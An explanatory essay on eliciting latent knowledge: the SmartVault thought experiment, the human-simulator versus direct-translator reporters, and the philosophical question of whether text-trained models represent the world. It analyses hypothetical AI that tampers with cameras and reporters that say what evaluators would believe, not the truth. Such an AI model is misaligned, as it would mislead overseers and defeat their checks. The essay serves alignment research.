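# Human simulators, direct translators, and whether a trained model's states are about text or about the world

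## What are the human simulator and the direct translator?

The direct translator and the human simulator are two kinds of question-answering AI system. Both use a model that has learned to predict observations, such as camera footage, and both answer questions about the situation behind those observations. The direct translator puts the predicting model's own representation of the situation into human language. The human simulator works out what a person would believe on seeing the same observations and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers where people can tell for themselves what is going on, and different answers where people would be fooled. A developer who checks only the first kind of case therefore cannot tell which system training has produced.

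Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the human simulator and the direct translator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making powerful AI systems safe. They named the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including about things that humans cannot check. Both terms are still in use. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), for example, use them in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* to explain how a model could track the truth internally while its outputs follow whatever an evaluator can see.

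"Latent" here means hidden from the person asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, and add that the person may lack skill rather than data. In one of their examples, a drone streams its camera images and laser range readings to an operator. The operator has all the drone's data but cannot interpret a cloud of laser points, while the drone's model may infer from it the size and shape of an object ahead. The object's shape is a latent variable, a feature of the world that the questioner cannot observe directly.

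### The SmartVault

The 2021 report's central example is an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. The right combination of these can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so they have an AI do it.

The core of that AI is a predictor, which takes the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted footage would get a good rating. The design is attractive because the owner never has to understand a plan, and many useful plans are far too complicated for a person to follow.

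The weakness of ranking plans by their footage is that the footage looks the same whether the diamond is safe on its pedestal, a robber has left a convincing fake, or a robber has doctored the camera. The search therefore ranks these outcomes equally, and nothing stops it from choosing a plan that itself tampers with the camera. More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a clever enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

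Their alternative is for the owner to ask the predictor, which might work because the predictor seems to already contain the information the owner needs. If it correctly predicts what a doctored camera will show, it could hardly do so without taking the doctoring into account somewhere in its computation.

To ask the predictor questions, the developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's computation about the situation and then branches off to answer in words. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything from the video and the actions. The AI sometimes tries to tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. People answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and the reporter learns to match their answers. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering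 honestly when a much stronger AI runs the vault and nobody can follow the plans. Christiano and colleagues think this is plausible on its face, because the predictor already has an understanding of the situation and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. They then look for ways the strategy could fail.

### Two reporters in a Bayes net

The counterexample assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a rule that sets the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together the rules assign a probability to every combination of values for all the nodes, so fixing some nodes to their observed values yields probabilities for the others.

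"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that a real neural network is unlikely to be as simple as a Bayes net. But the goal is a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and a Bayes net is one coherent way for it to reason, so a method that fails in that case doesn't meet the goal. The report also doubts that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

The predictor's net has nodes for the actions and for both parts of the video, the one before the vault acts and the one after, with many other nodes in between. Some of these could be high-level ("Is the diamond in the room?") and some very low-level ("What is the voltage on this wire?"). To make a prediction, the model fixes the first part of the video and the actions, computes probabilities for everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. If it predicts a diamond on camera because a robber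 will tamper with the camera, the tampering has to appear somewhere in those probabilities.

The humans who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. They watch both parts of the video, look at the actions, infer values for their nodes, and answer each question using the nodes it concerns.

A direct translator computes the value of each human node from some of the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to the value that covers its location. It then answers from the human nodes, and need not use what the camera shows.

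A human simulator carries over only the first part of the video, the actions, and the predicted second part. It runs the human's inference on these to work out how a person who had seen them would set every node, and answers from the result. It therefore fills in the human's net with what the human would believe, whereas the direct translator fills it in with what the human ought to believe.

Christiano and colleagues also write out both reporters as short programs for a toy world, John Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die by three fixed rules. There the predictor tracks individual cells. The inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain the changing counts by positing objects, such as a thing of size five that drifts diagonally. Let $w$ be a complete history of the cells, $P(w \mid o)$ the predictor's probability for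 that history given the observations $o$, and $h$ a history told in terms of the inhabitants' objects. Square brackets stand for 1 if what they enclose is true and 0 if it is false. Asked how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time, the reporters compute

$$\text{translator} = \sum_w P(w \mid o)\,[\,w \text{ has the object's cell pattern there}\,]$$

$$\text{simulator} = \sum_w P(w \mid o) \sum_h P_{\text{human}}(h \mid \text{obs}(w))\,[\,h \text{ has the object there}\,]$$

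where $\text{obs}(w)$ is what the inhabitants would observe if $w$ were the actual history. In the translator's sum the history itself settles the answer. In the simulator's sum the history counts only through how it would look, and two histories that look the same contribute in the same way, however different they are underneath.

Suppose that, for a certain plan for the vault, the predictor assigns 97% probability to histories in which a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake and 3% to histories in which the robber gives up and the diamond stays. The footage looks the same in all of them, and a person who watched it would be 99% sure that the diamond was there. When asked for the probability that the diamond is in the room, the direct translator gives 3% and the human simulator gives 99%, even though both use the same predictor and it has made no mistake. Now suppose instead that in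 nearly every history a clumsy thief carries the diamond out in full view, and the footage shows an empty pedestal. Both reporters then give a probability close to zero.

All the training cases are like the clumsy thief, so the two reporters give identical answers on them and have the same loss, the numerical penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. If anything, the simulator scores better, because the labels came from people watching videos, and a reporter that imitates those people also reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues set such mistakes aside as a more tractable problem, and in their report they mostly look for training data or penalties that would favour the direct translator.

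The same problem can arise without cameras, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of a system trained to say whether code is correct. A human engineer provides the training labels, all of which are right. The system may learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two would differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. Friedl and colleagues prefer the name "evaluation simulator" for the bad outcome, in which the system predicts the verdict, because the evaluator need not be a person.

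They also distinguish truthful answers, which are true, from honest answers, which give the value that the system considers most probable. The goal of ELK is honesty, so a direct translator is working correctly even when it passes on a predictor's misjudgement about the robber.

Training might also find reporters other than these two. One proposal for weeding out human simulators was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would think consistent with the footage. Its answers depend on the predictor's state but convey nothing about what that state represents.

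### What translation takes for granted

Calling a reporter a translator assumes that there is something to translate. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely what the functions from the predictor's nodes to the human's should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their working picture is that each net predicts well because of some real correspondence between its parts and the world. Translation would then combine two correspondences, one from the predictor's nodes to the world and one from the world to the human's nodes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, likewise places the core difficulty in learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

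The two ends of such a chain would have to share what philosophers call content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains content as what someone says, thinks, believes or hopes for. It is distinct from the state that has it, which philosophers call the vehicle. When someone sees a cab coming, in an example from Martínez (2025), *Mental Representation*, the vehicle is some activity in the brain, and the cab it is about is out in the street. States with content can also be wrong. The sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning when Colleen is well, and is then false. Similarly, someone who looks at a white wall under a hidden red lamp and takes the wall to be red has misrepresented it. Smoke in a forest can't be false in this way, because it is a sign of fire only if there was a fire. A state can also represent something further back in the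 causal chain than its immediate cause. Neuroscientists want to say that activity in one visual area of the brain represents the yellow of the cab, and not merely the activity in an earlier visual area that caused it.

In the vault example, suppose some internal state of the predictor is active in ordinary cases where the diamond is on its pedestal, and also when a perfect fake is there instead. If the state's content is that the diamond is on the pedestal, the state is false when the fake is there. If its content is that the camera will show a diamond, the state is correct, and a reporter that read it out as "the diamond is there" would be mistranslating it. Christiano and colleagues stipulate the content of such states by labeling the nodes in their diagrams, but a trained network has no such labels.

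### When does a model know better?

Christiano and colleagues run their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would go wrong. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. The researchers do not define knowledge, but the clearest sign that a model knew its answer was wrong is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

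An appendix spells this out in seven informal tests. Let $Z$ be the fact that the question is about, for instance whether the diamond is in the room. The model has given one answer on a particular input, and the breaker wants to show that it knew a rival answer to be better. It is strong evidence for this if:

1. the question is unambiguously about $Z$, something out in the world, both on this input and throughout the relevant training examples;
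2. the two answers are very different;
3. $Z$ has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them;
4. the model understands how the human uses the relevant words, well enough to predict what the human would say about hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly in cases where the human could judge $Z$, if that lowered its loss;
5. $Z$ matters to the model's original training task, so that the best output depends on it;
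6. some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with $Z$, and that correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss;
7. on this very input, and because of that same feature, the model's output scores much better in the actual world than it would have done had the answer it gave been the better one.

The sixth test is the most important, because correlations are easy to find in a large network. If robbers mostly come at night, a feature that tracks the time of day will correlate with theft, but nobody would conclude from this that the model knew of a theft. The test requires that the correlation hold across conditions and that the model predict better because the feature correlates with $Z$. This is close to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what it was selected or trained to do.

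The seventh test doesn't fit the report's leading example neatly. The camera shows a diamond whether the real one stayed where it was or a perfect fake hides its theft. So the predictor's output might have scored just as well had the diamond never left, and on that comparison the example fails the test. It passes if the theft leaves some mark on the footage that the predictor gets right, as in another of the report's stories, where a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. One awkward case doesn't refute the tests, since Christiano and colleagues say that they are not necessary conditions and speak only loosely of "some kind of counterfactual". The case still matters, because the better the fake, the less difference the diamond itself makes to anything the predictor was trained to get right.

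On the larger issue, they think one can proceed without a theory. For every training method they consider, they say there is a case in which "we can recognize knowledge when we see it". They do not expect a formal definition before someone has solved the problem, and until then they rely on human judgement. This is a reasonable way to refute proposals, because one clear failure is enough, but it is a weaker way to establish that a proposal has worked. The tests also cannot serve as an account of content, because they presuppose it. The first requires that the question be about something in the world, and the fourth requires that the model understand words.

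### Only the clear cases

The method depends on what the report calls "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, in situations where the right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. This includes a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original, but not one who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years. A reporter that handles the second case badly has not failed at narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues think that narrow answers may be enough for safety. In their view, if AI systems keep people alive and well and leave them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions for later, and by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and well, something has already gone badly wrong.

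The restriction does not require the model to share human concepts. One example is an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, with no notion of a lasting object. It should still say yes when asked whether a chair is the same one that someone sat on a minute ago. If somebody has since swapped the chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The reporter has to get the broad causal story of why things look as they do right, but it need not explain the parts that are beyond human understanding.

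The case is harder when the human concept is itself mistaken. Suppose people blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, while an AI's model of the disease involves viruses. If ten guests fall ill with the flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would have the AI say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people explain by that word. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that it was not miasma. But they would not count a failure here against a training method, because the human theory is too poor to support clear answers, and they regard what the AI ought to say as a philosophical question.

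The chair and the miasma are both cases of ontology mismatch, in which a model divides up the world in terms that do not match human ones. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where people might not recognise the model's internal workings as concepts at all. To discuss these, they turn from imaginary vaults to large language models. Some of the computation inside such a model is recognisable, but much of it is not. If this remains true as models overtake human abilities, they write, it will become less and less clear whether a model is using words to explain its own beliefs or only to predict what a human would say.

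## Does a model trained to predict text represent only text?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers give it the start of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions over a huge collection of writing, the model is good at continuing text and has received no other kind of input.

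The text-or-world question is whether the states of a model trained to predict text represent only patterns in its data or also the things the data describe. The same question applies to any predictor, including the SmartVault's, whose data are video. It is more pressing for text because what a camera records usually depends on what is in front of it, while people often write about things that are absent, long past, imaginary or untrue, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*.

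The two readings can be hard to tell apart even in a simple case. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, discuss a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Li and colleagues treat the neuron's activity as a model of the writer's state of mind. But the activity could also be a summary of the wording so far, which would help with prediction just as much, because an angry review usually stays angry.

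### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn what text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, which concern something outside language. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Training on form alone, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, gives a model the expressions but not the intents, so in their view it has no way to learn how the two are related.

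In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. This may satisfy A, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't send anything useful.

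The story combines a claim about what the octopus lacks with a prediction about what it will fail to do. The prediction has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots handle such requests easily. This does not refute the argument outright, because Bender and Koller exempt systems also trained on something besides form, such as photographs or signals of whether a conversation succeeded, and most current chatbots have had some such training.

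Another doubt is how much real text counts as pure form. In another of their examples, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub has to execute a program. They say it could not do this without having seen what programs output. But they concede that the code includes unit tests, which list inputs with their correct outputs, and that a learner able to recognise these would have partial access to meaning. Ordinary writing contains many similar pairings, such as questions with their answers, or recipes with complaints about the result.

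The claim about what the octopus lacks is harder to dismiss. The octopus could not say which was which if it were shown a coconut and a mango. But this concerns understanding words, which Williams notes is strictly separate from whether a system has internal states that represent the world. Suppose the islanders' messages change in many small ways whenever a storm is coming, and the octopus has a state that rises and falls with these changes and improves its predictions. It could have this state without being able to recognise a storm. The thought experiment does not settle whether the state is about storms or only about messages.

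The training objective does not settle whether a model represents only text. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) examines the inference from "the model has a purely syntactic objective" to "the model contains only syntax". This inference needs a further premise, that syntax is not enough to produce semantics, which is the point in dispute. The objective scores the model's predictions but does not specify how the model arrives at them.

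### Warsaw or Kraków

Williams approaches the question by asking what would count as a mistake. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Poland then moves its capital to Kraków. Until the news spreads, most people keep writing "Warsaw", and the model keeps producing it too because nobody has retrained it.

The answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals correctly, but it is still right if the task is to predict the most likely next word, because writers' habits have hardly changed. The model's parameters, computation and output are the same under both descriptions, and only the standard for judging the output differs.

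The choice of standard matters because a state can have content only if it can be wrong. On the kind of theory Williams considers, a state represents whatever it must match for the system to succeed at its task. A system that succeeds by giving true answers needs states that match Polish geography, while one that succeeds by giving likely words may only need states that match what people write about Poland. Williams proposes to choose between these descriptions based on what training rewarded.

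Even so, the task of the whole system does not determine what each of its parts represents. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a representation of the actual capital and then shift its output towards the sort of error such a writer would make. It would then have used a representation of the world to produce a statement that is false but a good prediction. Another model might produce the same output from associations between words alone. If the model in the Warsaw case uses a representation of the world, that representation became false on the day the capital moved, although the model's prediction remained correct.

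In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant concludes that language models represent text, treating them the way philosophers of science treat maps and scientific models. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone tries to use it to find their way around Brussels. Ruyant infers that norms of appropriate use, rather than users' intentions, determine what a map represents. Ruyant also rejects resemblance as a guide to what language models represent, because their parameters mix grammar with facts, anecdotes and their makers' preferences, and so do not resemble any one thing.

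When a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical body or for an English word. Ruyant thinks it stands for the word, because tokens are often fragments that name nothing (some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired"), and because developers train the models on texts rather than measurements of the world and call them models of language. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions. Developers define this class by choosing and cleaning the training data and later by tuning the model for uses such as chat. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the model helps the user imagine how an appropriate exchange would go, and confabulation is not a defect, because nobody designed the model to be accurate about the world.

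Ruyant admits that these reasons are debatable, and the one about fragments is weak. Letters of the alphabet don't name anything either, yet people use them to write about planets. The claim about confabulation is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, since Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that make a text appropriate. If a model's makers want accurate answers, an invented answer falls outside the class of texts the model is meant to represent, so it is a defect by that standard. The account concerns what a model represents for the people who use it. It doesn't rule out internal states that track the world, since Ruyant accepts that the idea of a model picking up hidden information about the world makes sense if representation is judged by resemblance.

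### Why predicting text might require the world

The case for such states starts from the fact that text has causes. People write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland largely because it is, and a model that tracks the causes of text can predict sentences it has never seen. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not keep up its impersonation without understanding, because it would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. Søgaard uses a similar observation in favour of language models. Most can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, yet they predict well, so they must have some other way to guess a missing word, whether it comes from a sonnet or a physics textbook. Søgaard argues that such guessing requires semantics.

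A network trained to predict text may learn a compact model of text rather than a model of the world. Researchers have found what look like maps of places, colours and board positions inside language models, but text itself already has much of this structure. Li and colleagues point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough model of geography and social relations. A map of Europe inside a language model might therefore be accurate only because it matches the way people write about Europe. For this reason, Li and colleagues say that a network has "learned" a world model only if an equally simple function could not have extracted the same model from the network's input.

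Similarity between different models also leaves open whether they represent the world or only text. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models come to organise information in similar ways because they all approximate a single underlying reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that the evidence fits equally well with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the measured similarity disappeared once they corrected for the chance matches that become more common as models grow.

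Even if a model's states encode a map of the world, the model may not use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models had trouble applying meanings set up in the prompt even when their internal states encoded them. How a model acquires such a map may also matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants that internal states can systematically track aspects of the world, but observes that a model acquires them by predicting text, not by acting in the world or inquiring into what is true. Externalists consider this difference decisive because they hold that meaning depends on a speaker's relations to their surroundings.

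### What the training loss rewards

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out exactly which differences in the world a text predictor has reason to register. Let $W$ be a finite set of possible states of the world, and let $P_w(\cdot \mid c)$ be the probabilities of each possible next token after the text $c$ when the world is in state $w$. Two states are linguistically equivalent if these probabilities are the same after every possible text:

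$$w_1 \approx_L w_2 \quad\text{if}\quad P_{w_1}(\cdot \mid c) = P_{w_2}(\cdot \mid c) \ \text{ for every } c$$

The Warsaw case does not quite meet this definition, because a few people know about the move and some of them will write about it, even if only in a decree or an invoice. If the capital had moved without ever affecting any text, the states of the world before and after the move would be linguistically equivalent.

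An encoding $p$ gives each state of the world a code, and it may merge two states by giving them the same code. Dalla Riva then asks how well the best possible predictor could do if it knew only the code $X = p(W)$ and the preceding text $C$. Its average loss on the next token $Y$ is

$$L^*(p) = H(Y \mid C, W) + I(Y; W \mid C, X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew the exact state of the world, since writers are not fully predictable. The second is the information about the next token that is lost by merging states. When an encoding merges several states, the best available prediction is the average of the best predictions for each state, and the second term measures how far those separate predictions lie from the average. It is zero only if the merged states have the same best prediction in every context that has nonzero probability in the training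 data.

A text predictor cannot lower its loss by separating linguistically equivalent states, which language cannot distinguish, however much text it is trained on. It can also merge states that language could distinguish, without raising its training loss, if the training data never include a text that bears on the difference. Adding another kind of data, such as images, can separate states that text alone did not. Of all the encodings that reach the lowest possible loss, the simplest merges every pair of states that the training data do not separate.

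Dalla Riva also considers what happens if training trades accuracy against simplicity, with a number $\beta$ for the price of complexity. It is then worth splitting a merged group into parts $A$ and $B$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{JS}_\lambda(\bar P_A(\cdot \mid c), \bar P_B(\cdot \mid c))\big] > \beta\, h(\lambda)$$

The left side is the average gain in prediction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how much the predictions for $A$ and $B$ differ, and is zero when they are the same. On the right, $\lambda$ is the share of the group's probability that belongs to $A$, and $h(\lambda)$ is the extra information needed to specify whether the world is in $A$ or $B$. Distinctions that rarely help with prediction are therefore lost first. The penalty is idealised, and Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training applies it.

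Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, behaved roughly as the theory predicts. One experiment trained them on code in Lisp, a programming language that depends heavily on matching brackets, without labelling any of the code as balanced or unbalanced. Models trained only on code with its brackets removed predicted well-formed code no better than code with scrambled brackets (a score difference of −0.002). The difference rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did. In another experiment, models trained on English, French and German did worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an unknown script.

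These experiments test the mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can learn about anything outside text from text, because their "states of the world" are the language of a passage or the balance of its brackets, which are both facts about text. The theory defines a model's encoding by which states lead to different predictions, so it doesn't describe the model's activations. It also describes the best achievable loss without showing that training will reach it.

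### The fake diamond again

The mathematics doesn't require tokens to be words, so it can also describe the SmartVault's predictor, with video frames as tokens. If the training footage would be the same whether the pedestal held the real diamond or a perfect fake, merging those two states of the world doesn't make predictions worse, and the simplest of the best predictors has one code for both. A direct translator would then have no difference to report. A predictor with separate codes would do equally well, so training would neither penalise nor reward the distinction.

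Now suppose that in one context out of a hundred, the next frame shows the result of a test that real diamonds always pass and fakes always fail. If the two states are equally likely, a predictor that merges them can at best give each result a probability of one half in these contexts. This adds one bit to its loss each time, or 0.01 bits per prediction on average. Under the idealised penalty, the distinction is worth keeping as long as $\beta$ is below 0.01. This threshold depends on how often the footage shows the test. It stays the same if fakes are rare, because the gain from the distinction and the penalty for keeping it shrink in proportion.

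The predictor must also be able to tell from its inputs which state the world is in, whereas Dalla Riva's encoding assigns codes to states of the world directly. The SmartVault's predictor may be able to infer from the action sequence that a particular plan lets a robber swap the diamond. If the inputs were the same with and without a swap, it could at most estimate the probability of a swap. Training can therefore reward a separate state for the fake only if the swap is reflected in both the predictor's inputs and what it has to predict.

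Even a predictor that separates the two situations may have no internal state that is about the diamond. Separating them improves its predictions only because the camera will show different things, so sorting situations by whether the diamond is real gives the same two groups as sorting them by how the test will look on camera. An internal state that tracks one therefore also tracks the other. As Landau and Keren stress, correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents. The loss doesn't determine it either, because it is the same whether the state means "this is a real diamond" or "the camera will show a stone that passes the test".

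## Is "human simulator or direct translator?" the same question as "text or world?"

When the SmartVault's owner asks whether the diamond is on its pedestal and the reporter answers "yes", there are three separate things to find out about that answer:

1. What are the predictor's states about? This is the text-or-world question, applied here to video.
2. Which of those states does the reporter use, and what does it do with them? This determines whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator.
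3. What does the word "yes" mean when the reporter produces it, if it means anything?

With people, what a memory is about, what an answer is based on, and what the answer means are clearly different things. A witness may remember that a driver ran a red light, guess that the lawyer would rather hear otherwise, and testify that the light was green. The memory is about the road, the testimony is based on a guess about the lawyer, and "the light was green" has its usual meaning. These three things are easier to confuse with a chatbot, because the user sees only the sentence.

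The two possible contents of the predictor's states and the two kinds of reporter make four combinations:

| | Reporter translates | Reporter simulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor's states are about the world** | Reads a board position off a game-playing model's activations and puts it into words | Represents Canberra as Australia's capital, but answers "Sydney" because an ill-informed writer would |
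| **Predictor's states are about the data only** | Describes what the camera will show, and has nothing to report about the diamond | Answers "Sydney" because the word often appears near "Australia" |

The board position comes from Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), its activations encode the full state of the board, and a linear read-out (a weighted sum of activations) recovers it with over 99% accuracy. A reporter that turned the read-out into sentences such as "there is a black disc on d3" would be a direct translator if the activations are about the board. That is open to doubt even here, because the list of moves determines the position, so a summary of the text and a picture of the board contain the same information. An accurate read-out also doesn't show that the model's picture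 is robust. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites evidence that transformers' world models are fragile when researchers perturb the structure of a task.

The two "Sydney" systems adapt Williams's two ways of imitating a writer who is bad at geography. Williams also suggests that "Australia" and "Sydney" probably occur together more often than "Australia" and "Canberra", so word statistics alone could produce the mistake. Both systems give the same wrong answer, but only one represents the right capital, so a better reporter could get the right answer only from that one.

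### A translator with nothing hidden to report

ELK assumes that the predictor has states about the things people want to ask about. Friedl and colleagues formalize this assumption by representing a system's beliefs as a causal model and stipulating that it has the same variables as the true causal model of the environment. If the system has no variable for the diamond, it has no value to consider most probable, so neither "yes" nor "no" counts as honest. They acknowledge this difficulty and leave open what it would mean to answer honestly in such a case.

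They also cite a theorem that gives some reason to expect very capable systems to have states about the world. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, a system that keeps making optimal decisions however conditions shift must have a nearly correct model of the causes at work. But the theorem applies only if the system's score depends on those causes in a suitable way. The SmartVault's predictor is scored only on footage, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a variable for something that never affects the footage, such as a swap that leaves no trace. The system's model of the world may also be only implicit in how its decisions vary, in which case a reporter would have no particular state to read.

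Suppose the predictor's states are only about footage. A faithful translator could describe the footage in words, but the owner already has the predicted video. The owner might learn more by requesting other predictions, such as what the camera would show if a jeweller came in and tested the stone, though a plan that tampers with the camera could fake that scene too. To answer "yes" or "no" about the diamond itself, the reporter would have to infer the answer from the footage and the actions. It might do this better than a person would, but it wouldn't be translating, because the predictor's states would contain nothing about the diamond to translate.

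A human simulator, by contrast, would work just as well as before. Christiano and colleagues point out that it needs only the video and the actions, so developers could replace almost everything else in the predictor without changing the simulator's answers. A direct translator depends on many details of the predictor and would start producing gibberish. They considered using this difference to penalise human simulators. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the idea to testing a suspect translator of Chinese by secretly playing them a recording in Japanese or Klingon. An honest translator would be lost, while a fraud would carry on fluently. The penalty fails in the worst case, because a simulator could learn to recognise its own predictor and produce nonsense when attached to any other. Still, the difference shows that a human simulator's success reveals little about whether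 the predictor has any states about the diamond.

### Why the questions can look the same

The best case for treating the two questions as one comes from language models. A model that has only been trained to predict text has no separate reporter. When someone types a question, the model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is roughly what a person would have written there. If the model's states are only about text, it has nothing to base an answer on except what a person would write.

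Christiano and colleagues remark that a language model might be explaining its own beliefs or only predicting human speech. This seems to fit the picture, since a model would seem to need states about the world to have beliefs of its own, while a model of text could only predict what people would say. But they were worried about ontology mismatch, where people might be unable to recognise a model's beliefs, and that worry presupposes that the model has beliefs.

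Alexander also starts from language models and arrives at ELK. A weak model asked what happens if you break a mirror answers that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Alexander supposes, without having tried it, that the advanced model would call this a superstition if asked whether it was true. On Alexander's account, the model has made no mistake, because its goal is to predict how texts end, and texts about broken mirrors often end with bad luck. Adding "tell me the truth" to the question might help, but only because of how texts containing that phrase tend to continue. It could also backfire, since people mostly say it when they expect a lie.

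Alexander then imagines developers rewarding true answers and punishing false ones. This might only teach the model to say what its questioners believe is true. The essay next turns to the SmartVault, as if it were a larger version of the same problem.

The mirror example separates the two problems. The answer about seven years of bad luck looks wrong because the questioner doesn't believe in it. A human simulator would work out what the questioner believes and answer only that the mirror is broken. A direct translator with an accurate predictor would give the same answer. Only the model that continues familiar texts brings up bad luck. Predicting what people write about a subject is a different task from predicting what a particular person believes about it, even for a system that works only with words.

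*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) connects the two questions more carefully. It argues that language models learn the human world model rather than the physical world itself. The human world model is the compressed picture of their surroundings that people use to reason and make decisions. In support, the paper cites an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. If this is right, a reporter that faithfully translated a language model's states would be describing a human picture of the world, which sounds much like what a human simulator does.

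But a compressed picture of the world is still about the world, just as a street map without trees is still about the city. The picture also comes from millions of writers, while a human simulator has to answer as one particular person would. Suppose a model has learned from gemmologists' writing that a certain kind of glint means a diamond is fake. A direct translator could tell this to an owner who hadn't noticed anything wrong, but a simulator of that owner would answer that the diamond was there. The two would give the same wrong answer only where the writers and the owner share a mistake. If everyone who wrote about the flu blamed bad air, both reporters might blame it too.

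### People are not text

A human simulator works out what a person would *believe*, and beliefs are part of the world, so a strict human simulator has some states that are not about text. An honest witness and a lying one may both write "the light was green". A model that predicts only text need not distinguish them if they go on to write the same things, but a system that simulates the witnesses would have to represent what each one believes happened. The model that answers "Sydney" from word statistics belongs in the right-hand column only in a loose sense, because it gives the answer many people would give but doesn't represent any person.

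A strict human simulator can still exist when the predictor's states are only about data, because the states about people can be in the reporter. In the vault example, the predictor might track only patterns in footage, while the reporter takes the finished footage and works out what a viewer would conclude from it. The argument from language models doesn't apply here, because the predictor wasn't trained to predict what the viewer would say. The reporter has to learn about viewers from the labels people provide.

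Extensive knowledge of the world doesn't prevent simulation either. In the vault example, the simulator is wrong about the perfect fake even though its predictor is not. More knowledge might even make it a better simulator, because knowledge of the world includes knowledge of what people notice and miss.

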